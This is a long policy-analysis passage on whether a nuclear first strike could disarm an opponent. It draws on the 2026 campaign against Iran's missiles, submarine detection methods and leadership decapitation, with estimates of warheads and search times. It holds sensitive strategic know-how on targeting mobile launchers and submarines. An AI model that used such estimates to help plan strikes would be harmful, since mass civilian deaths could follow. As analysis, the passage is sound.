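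Much of this effort went to other targets, such as ships and drone sites. The White House counted only about 450 ballistic missile targets, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Military Operations Against Iran's Missile and Nuclear Programs* (2026).

Early claims held that Iran had lost most of its missile force. *Iran's Missile Firepower Has Almost Run Out*, from JINSA, a Washington institute that focuses on Israeli and American security, put Iran's losses at roughly 75 percent of its launchers. On March 9 President Trump said Iran's missiles were "down to a scatter".

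Intelligence reports from early April were much less encouraging than the Pentagon's count of more than 11,000 targets struck in five weeks. *The New York Times* reported on April 3 that Iranians were digging out bombed bunkers and silos and returning them to operation within hours, as quoted in Political Wire's *Iran Is Quickly Repairing Missile Bunkers* (2026). i24NEWS's *Iran retains significant missile capability despite weeks of US-led strikes* reports that many of the sites struck may have been dummies.

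At about the same time, CNN published *US intelligence assesses Iran maintains significant missile launching capability, sources say*, in which Britzky, Bertrand and colleagues reported that about half of Iran's launchers were intact. Israeli officers put the operational share at 20 to 25 percent. Much of the gap comes from definitions, since the Israelis left out launchers trapped underground and the American figure may have included them. If both services started from the same pre-war total, about a quarter of Iran's launchers were buried but not destroyed.

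Estimates of the missiles themselves varied even more. Israeli ministers heard that Iran had only 300 to 400 ballistic missiles left, according to Ynetnews' *Iran still has half its missile launchers despite weeks of strikes*. FDD's *Evaluating the Damage to Iran's Ballistic Missile Arsenal* (2026) cites an Israeli Air Force official who on April 5 put the number that could reach Israel at just over 1,000, down from about 2,500 before the war.

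In May *The New York Times* reported that, according to newer assessments, Iran had kept about 70 percent of both its mobile launchers and its missiles, and had regained access to about 90 percent of its underground missile sites. The *Inquirer* reprinted the article (The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. intelligence shows Iran retains substantial missile capabilities* (2026)). Iran kept this much partly because U.S. bunker-busting bombs were scarce. The Pentagon wanted to save some for a possible war with China or North Korea, so it often tried to trap the missiles by sealing tunnel entrances.

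Cooper told senators that such reports were "not accurate" but gave no number. Even FDD, a think tank that sees a strong case for more strikes, estimates that Iran kept half to two-thirds of its ballistic missiles and about half its launchers. FDD points out that the newspaper's 70 percent figure combined ballistic and cruise missiles, which could hide heavier losses of ballistic missiles.

### The November estimate

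In mid-November *The Wall Street Journal* reported an American intelligence estimate that Iran had 1,500 to 2,500 missiles. Even the lower figure was more than half the estimated pre-war stock, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Iran still has thousands of missiles despite war, US intelligence says*. Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Intel Says Iran Still Has 2,500 Missiles* (2026) noted that American officials had low confidence in the estimate. Jim Lamson, a former CIA analyst of Iran's military, told the *Journal* that such estimates can be "extremely low confidence even with all the classified information".

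The November figure also includes newly built missiles as well as survivors, because Iran had resumed production, mainly from components stored before the war. Bloomberg had reported a Western estimate that at least 1,700 missiles remained and that Iran was making about 50 a month, half the pre-war rate. It also reported that Iran had fired more than 2,200 since February, according to World Israel News' *Iran has 2,500 ballistic missiles in arsenal, US intel believes* (2026).

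These numbers are hard to reconcile. If 1,500 missiles are more than half the pre-war stock, that stock was under 3,000. After firing 2,200, Iran should have had fewer than 800 left even if the bombing destroyed none. Eight months of production at 50 a month would add about 400, for a total of 1,200 at most, which is still short of 1,500. Either Iran started with more missiles than analysts thought, or the estimates cover different kinds of missile. An attacker planning a disarming strike needs to know the starting number, and American intelligence apparently still didn't know it after nearly nine months of war. Later that month, Gulf News' *Has Iran's surviving missile arsenal changed Trump's war calculations?* still used the *Journal*'s estimate.

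### Where each hunt broke down

| Campaign | Main point of failure |
|---|---|
| V-weapons | Detection: Allied aircraft bombed abandoned sites and missed many of the new ones |
| Iraq | Identification and tracking: crews saw launches but lost the launcher |
| Kosovo | Identification and confirmation: pilots hit decoys, and claims far exceeded the wrecks |
| Iran | Strike and confirmation: bombs closed tunnels without destroying what was inside |

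*Square Peg in a Round Hole*, by the pseudonymous analyst secretaryrofdefenserock, argues that the campaign against Iran repeats those against V-weapons and Scuds, and that hunting launchers from the air is inherently difficult. The comparison is fair for the results, but the attackers in 2026 knew where many of the underground bases were, while pilots in 1991 rarely knew where a Scud was. Attackers who have found a base must still reach what is inside, which might be easier with nuclear weapons.

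In every campaign, attackers had difficulty confirming what they had destroyed. A satellite can photograph a collapsed tunnel entrance, but not the launcher behind it. Small Wars Journal (2026) attributes Iran's resilience partly to deep, redundant tunnels that made a full damage assessment nearly impossible.

### Suppression

Iran's missile fire fell 86 percent, from roughly 350 missiles a day at first to about 50 later, according to Kasapoglu's *Operation Epic Fury*. By March 25, missile and drone launches were down by more than 90 percent, according to US Central Command figures that Heinrichs cites in *How the First 100 Hours of Operation Epic Fury Shaped the Ceasefire*. CSIS's *Renewed Iran War Would Test Diminished Interceptor Inventories* found that when fighting resumed, Iran at first fired at a lower rate than it had before the ceasefire.

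A hunted force may fire less even if it survives, an effect called suppression. Many officials nonetheless treated this fall in fire as proof of destruction. Crews stay in their tunnels, wait for gaps in the enemy's patrols, or clear rubble. The United States and Israel added to the delay by bombing the bulldozers that Iranians used to reopen tunnel entrances.

The launcher counts give a rough idea of how much Iran's surviving launchers were suppressed. Suppose Iran's daily fire fell to 10 percent of its starting level. If half the launchers were intact, as American intelligence believed, the average survivor was firing at one-fifth of its original rate. If 20 to 25 percent were intact, as Israel estimated, it was firing at 40 to 50 percent of that rate. In either case, lost launchers explain only part of the fall in fire.

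Fear of being found is one reason for firing less. JINSA points out that every launch gives American and Israeli forces another chance to spot the launcher. If each launch carries a 10 percent risk of losing the launcher, it will fire about ten times on average before it is lost, but only twice if the risk is 50 percent. A commander who wants launchers for later in the war, or for the bargaining afterwards, will then keep most of them underground.

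But Iran may also have fired less for reasons unrelated to the hunt. FDD says Iran conserved its shrinking missile stock by relying more on drones, and the deaths of senior leaders may have disrupted orders. The rate of fire alone is not enough to distinguish these causes.

Suppression has military value. In 1991 Iraq launched about five Scuds a day for the first ten days and just over one a day after that. Middle East Forum's *Hunt the Archer, Not the Arrow* argues that the Scud hunt succeeded because it made Iraqi crews fire less often and less accurately, and helped keep Israel out of the war. In the June 2025 war with Iran, Israeli aircraft hit launchers as they left their bases and trapped other missiles underground by striking the tunnel entrances. This eased the pressure on Israel's missile defenses, according to FPRI's *Shallow Ramparts* (2025).

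In Kosovo, NATO hunted mobile anti-aircraft missiles but could confirm destroying only three of about 25 SA-6 batteries. However, the crews often kept their radars off to avoid attack, and a battery with its radar off posed little more threat to NATO's pilots than a destroyed one. NATO lost only two aircraft to enemy fire.

The same is not true of a nuclear launcher, because one that stays hidden for a week and then fires can still destroy a city. Suppression also lasts only while the attacker keeps up the pressure. Iran, for example, reopened its bases during the ceasefire.

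### Radar satellites

Finding launchers from orbit has become much easier since 1991. Radar satellites send out their own radio pulses, so they can take images at night and through cloud. Lieber and Press modeled North Korea because it is small and has few good roads, though its mountains hide some of them from any one angle. They calculated how much of the road network satellites and drones could see from several directions, and concluded that the country's launchers would have trouble staying hidden.

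The time between satellite images matters because a launcher can move before the next one is taken. If each satellite gets a usable view of a given place twice a day, 24 evenly spaced satellites would provide an image every 30 minutes, and 720 would provide one every minute. A launcher driving at 50 kilometers an hour can cover 25 kilometers in half an hour, and it keeps moving while the attacker's missile is in the air.

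Let *v* be the launcher's speed, *g* the gap between images and *f* the missile's flight time. In the worst case, the launcher could be anywhere within a radius of

*v*(*g* + *f*).

If one nuclear warhead disables any launcher within a distance *r*, the number of warheads needed to cover the whole circle is at least

[*v*(*g* + *f*) / *r*]².

The table assumes a speed of 50 kilometers an hour, a flight time of 10 minutes and a destructive radius of 3 kilometers, a plausible radius for a 100-kiloton warhead against an unprotected truck.

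| Gap between images | Satellites needed | Distance the launcher could cover | Minimum number of warheads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 24 | 33 km | 123 |
| 7 minutes | 100 | 14 km | 23 |
| 1 minute | 720 | 9 km | 9 |
| None | Constant watch | 8 km | 8 |

The first few dozen satellites help an attacker enormously. After that, the main limit is the missile's flight time, because launchers can move before the warheads arrive. Even an attacker who saw every launcher perfectly at the moment of firing would need eight warheads for each one. Destroying 100 moving launchers would therefore take about 800 warheads, though parked launchers are far easier to hit. The number could be much lower because real launchers cannot drive in every direction, and it would drop further if warheads could receive new coordinates in flight.

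Over countries as large as Russia and China, each satellite would also have less time for any one deployment area.

### Software, drones and decoys

An attacker would need software to find the launchers in all these images, and the hard part is avoiding false alarms. Suppose a country has 100 launchers among 100,000 trucks, and a program flags 99 percent of the launchers but also 1 percent of the ordinary trucks. That makes 99 launchers and about 1,000 trucks, so only 9 percent of the alarms are real. If the program flags only one in 10,000 ordinary trucks, about 91 percent are real. Better software might have solved much of the problem that tanker trucks caused in 1991.

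Decoys are harder to deal with, because their makers can test them against the kinds of sensors the attacker uses. If the country adds 300 good decoys, the attacker will face some 400 targets instead of 100, even if its program never flags an ordinary truck as a launcher. Researchers have also designed printed patterns that can hide a car from some image-recognition programs when placed on its roof. An attacker can combine radar, infrared cameras and intercepted radio signals, so the defender has to build decoys that resemble real launchers on all three.

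Drones can watch a tunnel exit for many hours and strike a launcher as soon as it emerges, but they can loiter only where air defenses are weak. Israel and the United States had air superiority over much of Iran. An attacker could hardly count on the same over Russia or China at the start of a nuclear war.

A defender can also attack the satellites. The United States, Russia, China and India have all destroyed satellites in tests, and jamming a radar satellite is cheaper than destroying it. In peacetime, such an attack could start the war it was meant to prevent. After the first warheads land, losing the satellites matters much less to an attacker who already has the target coordinates.

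Pimpale thinks that satellites and AI could locate most launchers even after a country has dispersed them, but he accepts that defenders could add tunnels and decoys fairly quickly. Tunnels are probably more reliable than decoys, because satellite radar can't penetrate a mountain, while decoys stop working once somebody learns to recognize them.

### A war of weeks and a strike of minutes

Homeland Security News Wire's *America Cannot Destroy Iran's Missiles. China's Will Be a Far Greater Challenge* argues that if two of the world's strongest air forces could not eliminate Iran's missiles, China's larger and more advanced force would be much harder to destroy. That conclusion is reasonable for a conventional war, but a nuclear first strike would differ in several ways, some of which would help the attacker.

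The conventional campaigns gave the attacker time to learn. Pilots could return the next day, and launchers revealed their positions when they fired. In a nuclear strike, a launcher that reveals itself by firing has already retaliated, and the attacker may have less than half an hour to find all the others. The attacker also has no time to confirm the first hits before the defender responds.

An attack on nuclear launchers must also succeed far more completely than an attack on conventional ones. A 90 percent fall in missile fire is a major success in a conventional war, but if 10 of 100 nuclear launchers survive, the attacker could lose ten cities or more.

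A nuclear warhead can destroy a launcher without hitting it directly. It could also wreck tunnel entrances far more thoroughly than the bombs used in Iran did, perhaps blocking them for longer than the crews inside could survive. Even blocking them for a few hours might help by giving the attacker time to launch a second wave. The shortage of bunker-busters that saved many Iranian missiles would not limit a country with thousands of nuclear weapons.

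The attacker's largest advantage would be surprise. Germany, Iraq, Yugoslavia and Iran all had warning, and Iran had been at war with the same enemies eight months earlier. According to Pimpale, Russia and China keep their mobile launchers in garrisons in peacetime, where an attacker could target them as it would target silos. He argues that missiles fired from submarines near the coast could arrive in under 10 minutes, while the defender's leaders would need at least 15 minutes to assess the warning and order a response. The attacker would then need to track launchers on the road only if the defender had already raised its alert.

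A defender can weaken this plan by always keeping a few launchers on the move. Suppose 10 of its 100 launchers are on patrol, and the attacker has an 80 percent chance of destroying each of those and is certain to destroy the rest. The chance of destroying all 100 is then only 11 percent. Patrols cost money and increase the risk of accidents, so governments tend to expand them only when they expect trouble. An enemy is also most likely to consider a first strike at such times, but many of the launchers may have left their garrisons by then.

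## Can every missile submarine at sea be found at the same time?

A country that keeps its mobile launchers in garrison until a crisis usually still has some missile submarines at sea. A surprise attack could destroy submarines in port as easily as launchers in garrison, so the fleet's ability to retaliate depends on the submarines on patrol.

| Country | Missile submarines | At sea |
|---|---|---|
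| United States | 14 | 8 to 10 |
| Russia | 11 in 2023 | 5 (assumed) |
| China | about 8 projected | 5 (assumed) |
| Britain | 4 | normally 1 |
| France | 4 | normally 1 |

The American figures come from the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Nuclear Modernization Programs*, and *Nuclear Submarine Fleets in 2026* (2026) gives the same total. The Russian and Chinese figures come from Stefanick's *Undersea nuclear forces* (2025). He assumes that each country would have five boats at sea in a war, and neither government publishes how many it usually has at sea.

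Britain and France have almost no redundancy at sea. An attacker would need to find only the one boat each has on patrol, so both countries depend on concealment. In 2009 two missile submarines, Britain's HMS Vanguard and France's Le Triomphant, collided in the Atlantic. Stefanick cites the accident to show how hard it is for modern submarines to detect each other. If both had sunk, each country might have lost its only boat on patrol.

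### How sound travels in the sea

Seawater absorbs light and radio waves, so navies search mainly by sound. In the deep ocean, warm water near the surface and dense water far below bend sound back toward the layer between them, where it can travel for hundreds of miles. The middle of this layer is roughly 600 to 1,200 meters down at mid-latitudes, according to *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026). The US Navy places arrays of underwater microphones to pick up the sound it carries.

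Passive sonar only listens, so it does not reveal the searcher. But *Passive Sonar Sensor Placement for Undersea Surveillance* (2025) explains that background noise can hide a quiet target. Noise in the deep South China Sea varies a hundredfold between winter and summer. In shallower water off the Chinese island of Hainan, a small change in direction can make the sound reaching a microphone 100 to 1,000 times weaker. Stefanick says such variations can shorten detection ranges more than decades of work to make submarines quieter have.

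The submarines have become much quieter too. He thinks the American Ohio class is probably the quietest in the world and that Russia's newest missile submarines may be close to it. China's are probably noisier, but a retired US Navy intelligence officer told Congress in 2018 that the United States could not be highly certain of finding them in a crisis.

Chinese naval researchers have calculated how far away American sonar could detect a submarine near the Miyako Strait, a 250-kilometer-wide passage between the East China Sea and the Pacific. An array towed behind a ship could detect a slow submarine at 1 to 6 kilometers and a fast one at up to 49. A large seabed array could detect a slow submarine at 5 to 63 kilometers and a fast one at up to 90. These are model predictions, and the United States does not publish its own figures.

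### Why one sighting is not enough

Suppose a hunter detects a missile submarine and then loses it. After an hour at 5 knots, the submarine could be anywhere within 5 nautical miles of where it was lost, an area of about 79 square nautical miles. The area grows with the square of the time, so after six hours the radius is 30 nautical miles and the area is about 2,800 square nautical miles.

An attacker with nuclear weapons does not need to know a submarine's exact position. According to Pimpale, a one-megaton nuclear depth charge can destroy a modern missile submarine up to 2.25 miles away.

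| Time since sighting | Where the boat could be (square nautical miles) | Minimum number of one-megaton charges, by area alone |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 20 | 2 |
| 1 hour | 79 | 7 |
| 6 hours | 2,800 | 236 |
| 24 hours | 45,000 | about 3,800 |

A real attack would need more charges than these minimums, because the circles they destroy must overlap to leave no gaps. A submarine is in one respect an easier target than a truck, because it moves more slowly. If an attacker knew where a submarine was half an hour ago, four charges could cover every place it might have reached. If that position were a day old, the attacker would need more warheads than any country has deployed. The attacker must therefore keep tracking the submarine until the weapons arrive.

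False alarms make tracking difficult. Suppose a sensor network divides 30 million square kilometers of ocean into squares 10 kilometers across and checks each one every hour. If it mistakes noise for a submarine only once in 10,000 checks, it will still report about 30 false contacts an hour, compared with perhaps nine real submarines. Software must then work out which contacts belong to the same moving object. Stefanick notes that if false alarms are too frequent, tracking can fail even with unlimited computing power, which limits how much AI can help.

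A nuclear attacker could tolerate some false contacts. Attacking 39 contacts with four charges each would take 156 charges. But the attacker would have to find every real submarine, and making the sensors more sensitive to catch the last one would also produce more false contacts.

### How long a search takes

Stefanick works through a search that strongly favors the attacker. Ten American attack submarines hunt five missile submarines, each patrolling its own area of 600,000 square kilometers. The Americans know the boundaries of these areas and send two hunters to each. A hunter moves at 10 kilometers an hour and detects everything within 10 kilometers, so it searches 200 square kilometers an hour.

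If the missile submarines stayed still, the hunters would find all of them within 63 days. But a moving submarine can enter water that the hunters have already searched. Let *A* be the size of the area, *s* the area that the hunters search per hour and *t* the number of hours. The chance that they have found the submarine is then about

1 − e^(−*st*/*A*).

After 63 days, the chance of having found any given submarine is only 63 percent. It reaches 95 percent after about 180 days, but a 95 percent chance of having found all five takes about 290 days. The hunters must also keep following each submarine they find while they search for the others.

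American submarines can roam a far larger area, tens of millions of square kilometers. Twenty hunters as good as those in Stefanick's example would take about 310 days to search 30 million square kilometers once. If they could hear a very quiet American submarine only within 1 kilometer, the search would take more than eight years.

The attacker must know where all the submarines are when it strikes. If it has an independent 95 percent chance of knowing the position of each of eight submarines, it has only a 66 percent chance of knowing all eight, compared with 95 percent against a single British submarine. To have a 99 percent chance of knowing all eight positions, it needs about a 99.9 percent chance for each.

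These calculations assume that the chance of finding one submarine is independent of the chance of finding another, which may be wrong. All 14 American missile submarines belong to one class, so a new sensor that could detect one would probably detect the others too. Having eight boats at sea protects against the chance discovery of a few, but much less against a weakness in concealment that they all share.

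### When the United States tracked Soviet submarines

The United States once followed Soviet missile submarines very successfully. In the late 1960s and 1970s, Soviet submarine missiles had such short ranges that many boats had to pass between Greenland, Iceland and Britain to threaten the United States. As Pimpale describes, a network of seabed microphones called SOSUS gave their rough positions, and the US Navy sent aircraft and attack submarines to locate them more precisely. Soviet crews had trouble hearing a submarine trailing them because their own boat's propulsion noise masked sounds from behind.

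In the 1980s, longer-range missiles let Soviet submarines stay in bastions, protected waters close to home. These waters were too shallow for the deep sound channel, but the Americans used towed arrays and tapped undersea communication cables. Admiral David Jeremiah, who had commanded the US Pacific Fleet, later told interviewers that "we could do a body count and know exactly where they were." *The Naval Intelligence Underpinnings of Reagan's Maritime Strategy* (Ford and Rosenberg, 2005) quotes his remark and reports that American strategy in that decade explicitly targeted these submarines to put pressure on Moscow.

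Long and Green think most experts underrated this tracking. In *Stalking the Secure Second Strike*, they add that the United States kept developing ways to find submarines and mobile missiles after the Cold War.

This record is a good reason to distrust public assurances that submarines cannot be found. Outside experts underestimated American tracking for decades, and might be doing so again. But Jeremiah was describing his own navy's success in one ocean, and nobody tested it with an attack. Conditions were also unusually favorable to the United States. Its attack submarines were much quieter than Soviet missile submarines, and it had 96 attack submarines in the Atlantic and Pacific in 1985, compared with 50 in 2022. Stefanick thinks the United States is very unlikely to regain that advantage over Russia or China.

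### Could sensors make the ocean transparent?

Some writers expect new sensors, drones and AI to make the ocean "transparent". Sandboxx's *New advances in submarine detection could upend nuclear deterrence* makes this case for general readers but gives no detection ranges. The published figures are a mix of model results, estimates and developers' claims.

| Method | Published range | Main physical limit |
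|---|---|---|
| Passive sonar | 1–63 km for a slow submarine | Background noise |
| Active sonar | About 50–100 km | Reveals the hunter |
| Wake radar | No reliable range for slow, deep submarines | Signal weakens with depth and low speed |
| Laser | 200 m below the surface | Clouds, and absorption by seawater |
| Magnetic sensors | About 1 km, with 6 km claimed | Signal falls with the cube of distance |
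| Antineutrino detectors | About 3 km for a fast submarine | Particles rarely interact with matter |

**Active sonar** sends out a pulse of sound and picks up the echo, so it can detect even a silent submarine. Hull coatings absorb some of the sound, though, and the target can usually hear the pulse from much farther away than the hunter can hear the echo, which gives it a chance to turn away. Active sonar is therefore more useful to a country guarding its own waters than to one searching in secret.

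**Wake radar** looks for small changes that a moving submarine makes at the sea surface. Radar satellites work at night and through cloud, and the best commercial ones can show details 25 centimeters across. In Chinese simulations, detection became much less likely if the submarine was deep or slow, or the wind was strong. A sharper image does not help if the wake never disturbs the surface. Pimpale thinks the method threatens Russian and Chinese submarines more than American ones, because their bastions are often shallow. But some Russian submarines patrol under sea ice, which blocks both radar and lasers.

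**Lasers** can reveal a submarine because light that bounces off its hull returns sooner than light from deeper water. According to Pimpale, China is developing a system that could reach 500 meters. Clouds block the beam, but he points out that an attacker can wait for good weather. The wait may be very long if the submarines are far apart. If each of eight submarines has an independent 50 percent chance of clear skies on a given day, all eight are under clear skies about one day in 256. At 30 percent, this happens about once in 42 years. Submarines in the same sea share much of the same weather, so waiting is more practical against a bastion, although clouds cover 50 to nearly 80 percent of the Taiwan Strait.

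**Magnetic sensors** detect the distortion that a steel hull causes in the Earth's magnetic field. The signal falls with the cube of distance, so extending the range from 1 to 6 kilometers requires a sensor 216 times as sensitive. In 2017, Chinese researchers reported a superconducting sensor with a 6-kilometer range. If the sensor worked from aircraft, a hundred planes flying at 400 kilometers an hour could search 30 million square kilometers in under three days. But an attacker could hardly hide such a search, and the first sightings would be days old when it ended. A more sensitive sensor would also pick up magnetic decoys from farther away.

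Nuclear reactors emit particles called antineutrinos, which no submarine can block. Hallsjö (2026), in *Locating nuclear-powered submarines with antineutrinos*, calculates that a 20,000-ton detector in the Strait of Gibraltar would have about a 51 percent chance of detecting a submarine passing 3 kilometers away at 18 knots, recording an average of only 1.6 antineutrinos from its reactor. In his main model the signal is proportional to the square of the submarine's speed, so at 5 knots the average would be about 0.12. Covering the gap between Greenland, Iceland and Britain equally well would take about 133 detectors. Pimpale hopes that quantum effects could make detectors vastly smaller, but says nobody knows whether that is physically possible.

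Drones could carry several of these sensors, but cheap drones can detect submarines only at short range. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) points out that they would therefore be more practical in narrow passages, which require fewer drones.

Following a submarine also takes a lot of energy. Chinese researchers estimated that a large underwater drone with an advanced power system could travel 2,780 kilometers at 5 knots, or for about 12 days. A nuclear submarine can stay submerged for months, so each drone would have to hand over to another wherever the submarine had gone. Stefanick assumes that drones could call one another from 10 kilometers away, and calculates that covering 10 million square kilometers would take about 100,000 of them. He doubts that they could send signals that far without the submarine hearing them.

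### What the submarines' owners can do

A submarine can go deeper or slow down, which weakens most of the signals that hunters look for. Its navy can also jam sensors, cut their cables or send out decoys. Russia's Rubin design bureau advertises an underwater drone, the Surrogat, that imitates a submarine and can travel 1,400 kilometers, though outsiders cannot confirm that it works. Shallow water filters out high frequencies, so a recording of a submarine is harder to tell from a real submarine at a distance.

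Hunters in a bastion also risk being found. Suppose that, on average, a hunter would take 60 days to find a missile submarine and local sensors would take 20 days to find the hunter. If both searches are random, the sensors will find the hunter first 75 percent of the time. More sensors would raise that percentage. A missile submarine can also lead a suspected follower past friendly microphones, a tactic CIA analysts called "delousing".

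Stefanick expects new technology to help the owners of missile submarines more than the hunters. Near their own coast, the owners can run cables to shore, recharge drones and use active sonar openly. A foreign navy would have to do similar work far from home, in secret. In 2017, China announced a plan to spend about $300 million over five years on underwater surveillance in the South and East China Seas.

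Pimpale makes the strongest recent case that a country could find all of another's missile submarines at once. He accepts that no country can do this today and that no single sensor would be enough. But he thinks a country with a large lead in AI could build the necessary network of combined sensors in two to four years, mainly because AI would make development cheaper and faster. He expects a new class of submarine to take at least five to seven years even with very advanced AI, so the defender might be vulnerable for several years.

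But the defender could change its patrols and build decoys and jammers much sooner than it could build new submarines, provided it knew what the attacker was doing. Pimpale suggests that the attacker could hide its preparations by adding radar to communications satellites such as Starlink. That could conceal the satellites' purpose, but slow, deep submarines would still be hard to detect.

He also argues that an attacker might not need to find every boat. It could rely on missile defense, or keep weapons in orbit to destroy a submarine soon after its first launch. The orbital approach would require a weapon within reach of every possible launch point, and treaty law forbids nuclear weapons in orbit. An American submarine carries up to 20 missiles, so the weapon would have to arrive almost immediately to stop the rest. The last option he describes is jamming the radio signals that tell submarines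 to fire.

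## Does killing or isolating the leadership prevent retaliation?

A missile submarine that survives an attack can retaliate only if its crew receives an order to fire or already has permission to fire without one. Decapitation means killing or isolating leaders so that surviving forces receive no orders. It appeals to attackers because a country has far fewer leaders and transmitters than missiles.

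### Why command looked like the weakest part

Before crews can retaliate, someone must recognize an attack, someone with authority must decide how to respond, and the crews must receive a message they can verify. In the early 1980s, the United States did much of this from a small number of unprotected sites. In his 1981 article *Nuclear Decapitation*, the political scientist John Steinbruner estimated that fewer than 100 well-aimed warheads could leave American forces without central control. He thought even 50 would probably prevent a coherent response. By comparison, an attack on the American silos would have taken about 2,000 warheads.

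Steinbruner expected some bomber, submarine and missile crews to retaliate against the Soviet Union without central direction and do enormous damage.

Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer, argued in *Strategic Command and Control* (1985) that analysts had counted surviving weapons for decades and neglected the network that would carry the orders to use them. He thought the weakness of this network pushed commanders toward launching under attack, while they still could. Paul Bracken, in *The Command and Control of Nuclear Forces* (1983), worried more that military commanders would loosen controls in a crisis so that forces could still fire if Washington were destroyed. The president would then serve less to order an attack than to restrain the many commanders able to launch one, and an attack on Washington might remove that restraint.

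Peter Feaver, another political scientist, called the underlying problem the "always/never" dilemma. Nuclear weapons should always fire when a lawful leader orders it and never fire otherwise, but measures that advance one goal tend to hinder the other.

Suppose a country has 30 missile units. Each unit permitted to fire without orders has a 10 percent chance of surviving an attack and retaliating, and a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of firing by mistake. If only one unit has permission, the chance of retaliation after decapitation is 10 percent, and the chance of a mistaken launch over 40 years is 0.4 percent. If all 30 have permission, the chance of retaliation rises to 96 percent and the chance of a mistaken launch to 11 percent.

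### Successors and bunkers

The simplest remedy is to name successors and keep them apart. In the United States, the vice president is first in line to succeed the president, followed by the leaders of the two houses of Congress and then the Cabinet. The journalist James Mann reports that during the Reagan administration, officials rehearsed sending three teams from Washington to different places, each with a Cabinet member ready to become president. The government also built relocation sites, including bunkers at Raven Rock in Pennsylvania and Mount Weather in Virginia.

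A successor can replace a leader who is killed, and a bunker can protect leaders from all but a very close or powerful hit. Neither helps if the survivors cannot communicate with the forces. A bunker loses much of its value once the enemy knows where it is. Congress had a secret bunker under a hotel in West Virginia until *The Washington Post* revealed it in 1992.

This remedy adds little risk of an unauthorized launch but can create confusion about who is in charge. When a gunman shot President Reagan in March 1981, Secretary of State Alexander Haig told reporters that he was in control at the White House, although three people were ahead of him in the line of succession. During a nuclear attack, two officials might each believe they were president and give different orders.

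### Command posts in the air

From February 1961 to July 1990, the US Air Force always had a command aircraft called Looking Glass in flight, with a general on board. If an attack destroyed the underground launch centers, the crew could launch Minuteman missiles by radio. Other aircraft, known as TACAMO ("take charge and move out"), relay orders to submarines. They trail wire antennas several miles long, because only very low radio frequencies reach a submarine's antenna below the surface.

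These aircraft protect against the loss of fixed command posts and transmitters. They can stay up only as long as their fuel, engines and crews last, and after a large attack they may have nowhere to land. They add little risk of mistaken use if the crew can only pass on the president's order, but they add more if a general on board is authorized to give the order himself, because he is one more person who could misread the situation.

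### Permission in advance

In the late 1950s, President Eisenhower gave some senior commanders authority to use nuclear weapons if an attack left no time for a presidential decision. Such delegation makes retaliation possible even if the president is killed or communications fail. But it also allows people with less information, and perhaps no knowledge of what diplomats are doing, to start or widen a nuclear war.

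Orders written in advance may also be poorly suited to the actual attack. According to White House meeting notes published by the National Security Archive, until October 1968 standing instructions called for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the president died or went missing during an attack, even if only one of them had attacked and even if the attack was conventional or accidental. President Johnson approved changes that allowed smaller responses.

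Britain uses letters to delegate the decision on whether to retaliate. Each new prime minister handwrites identical instructions for the commanders of the four missile submarines, who keep them in a safe and open them only if an attack seems to have destroyed the British government. The prime minister can reportedly tell them to retaliate, not retaliate, use their own judgment, or join an allied navy. Officials destroy the letters unopened when the prime minister leaves office.

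These letters of last resort allow Britain to retaliate even if its entire government is lost, as long as one submarine survives. An enemy doesn't know the instructions in them, so it cannot count on restraint. The main danger is that a commander might wrongly conclude that Britain is gone. One of the checks is reportedly whether BBC Radio 4 is still broadcasting, but a large power failure could also interrupt it. British crews don't need a code from shore to fire, so preventing an unauthorized launch depends on requiring several people on board to cooperate.

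### Perimeter

The Soviet Union put a partly automatic system called Perimeter into service in 1985. Blair helped make it public in 1993, and David Hoffman described it in *The Dead Hand* (2009), partly from the recollections of Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who had worked on it.

In a crisis, the leadership could switch the system on. If sensors then detected nuclear explosions on Soviet territory and the links to the General Staff failed, authority to launch would pass to a few duty officers in a deep bunker. They could fire command rockets, which would fly across the country broadcasting launch orders to the surviving missiles. Designers had considered a fully automatic version, but by Yarynich's account the leadership rejected it.

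Perimeter protected against the loss of both leaders and ordinary communications. Yarynich thought it also made a hasty launch less likely, because a leader who doubted a warning could switch the system on and wait. But a single nuclear accident during a crisis might both set off the sensors and cut the communication links, leaving the officers in the bunker to decide with almost no other information. The Soviet Union also kept Perimeter secret, so it could do little to deter American planners who didn't know it existed.

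### The strikes on Iran's leaders

Iran's leadership came under the heaviest attack of this kind in 2026, in a war fought with conventional weapons. American and Israeli strikes on February 28, the first day of the war, killed Supreme Leader Ali Khamenei, the defense minister, the army chief of staff and the commander of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, according to The National's *Iran's 'mosaic defence'*. The Guards, a separate force from the regular army, control Iran's ballistic missiles.

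According to *Managing chaos* (Giustozzi, 2026), Khamenei mostly lived in bunkers and moved often. But he held that morning's meeting at his residence to spare senior colleagues the indignity of traveling through tunnels, and someone told the Americans about it. Giustozzi relies partly on unnamed sources in the Guards, so this detail may be wrong.

Iran had prepared for losses like these. According to Mohan's *Mosaic Defence* (2026), its planners watched Iraq's highly centralized army collapse within about 26 days of the American invasion in 2003. Two years later Mohammad Ali Jafari, a Revolutionary Guards general, set out a doctrine called "mosaic defense", and the Guards later reorganized into 31 provincial commands that could keep fighting if they lost contact with Tehran. Reuters' *Iran’s Revolutionary Guards take wartime lead, ensuring harder line, sources say* quotes a deputy defense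 minister as saying that each commander had named successors three ranks down. L'Orient Today reports that commanders had also delegated tasks well before the attack.

Named successors help most when they stay apart. If an attacker has an independent 50 percent chance of killing each of four people, it has about a 6 percent chance of killing all four. If they all attend the same meeting, the chance of killing all four could be 50 percent.

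### The units that kept firing

Iran's forces were firing within hours. By March 1, the United Arab Emirates, Kuwait and Bahrain had reported intercepting a combined 307 ballistic missiles and 969 drones, according to figures from the Institute for the Study of War (2026). Foreign Minister Abbas Araghchi said that day that units were acting on "general instructions" given in advance. After a month of strikes, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described Iran's military as degraded but still a stubborn foe.

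Many accounts credit the 31 provincial commands with the retaliation, and Mohan writes that each had its own missiles and drones. But Little (2026) writes in *Constrained Shield* that the Guards' Aerospace Force holds the ballistic missiles. *Iran Likely To Employ Varied External, Internal Defensive Strategies in LSCO* (2025), an American military paper from the year before the war, described mosaic defense as guerrilla-style fighting inside Iran and treated long-range missiles as part of a different strategy. According to Giustozzi, each branch of the Guards began to operate autonomously and then decentralized internally. The missile crews therefore probably acted more on authority delegated within the Aerospace Force than on orders from provincial headquarters.

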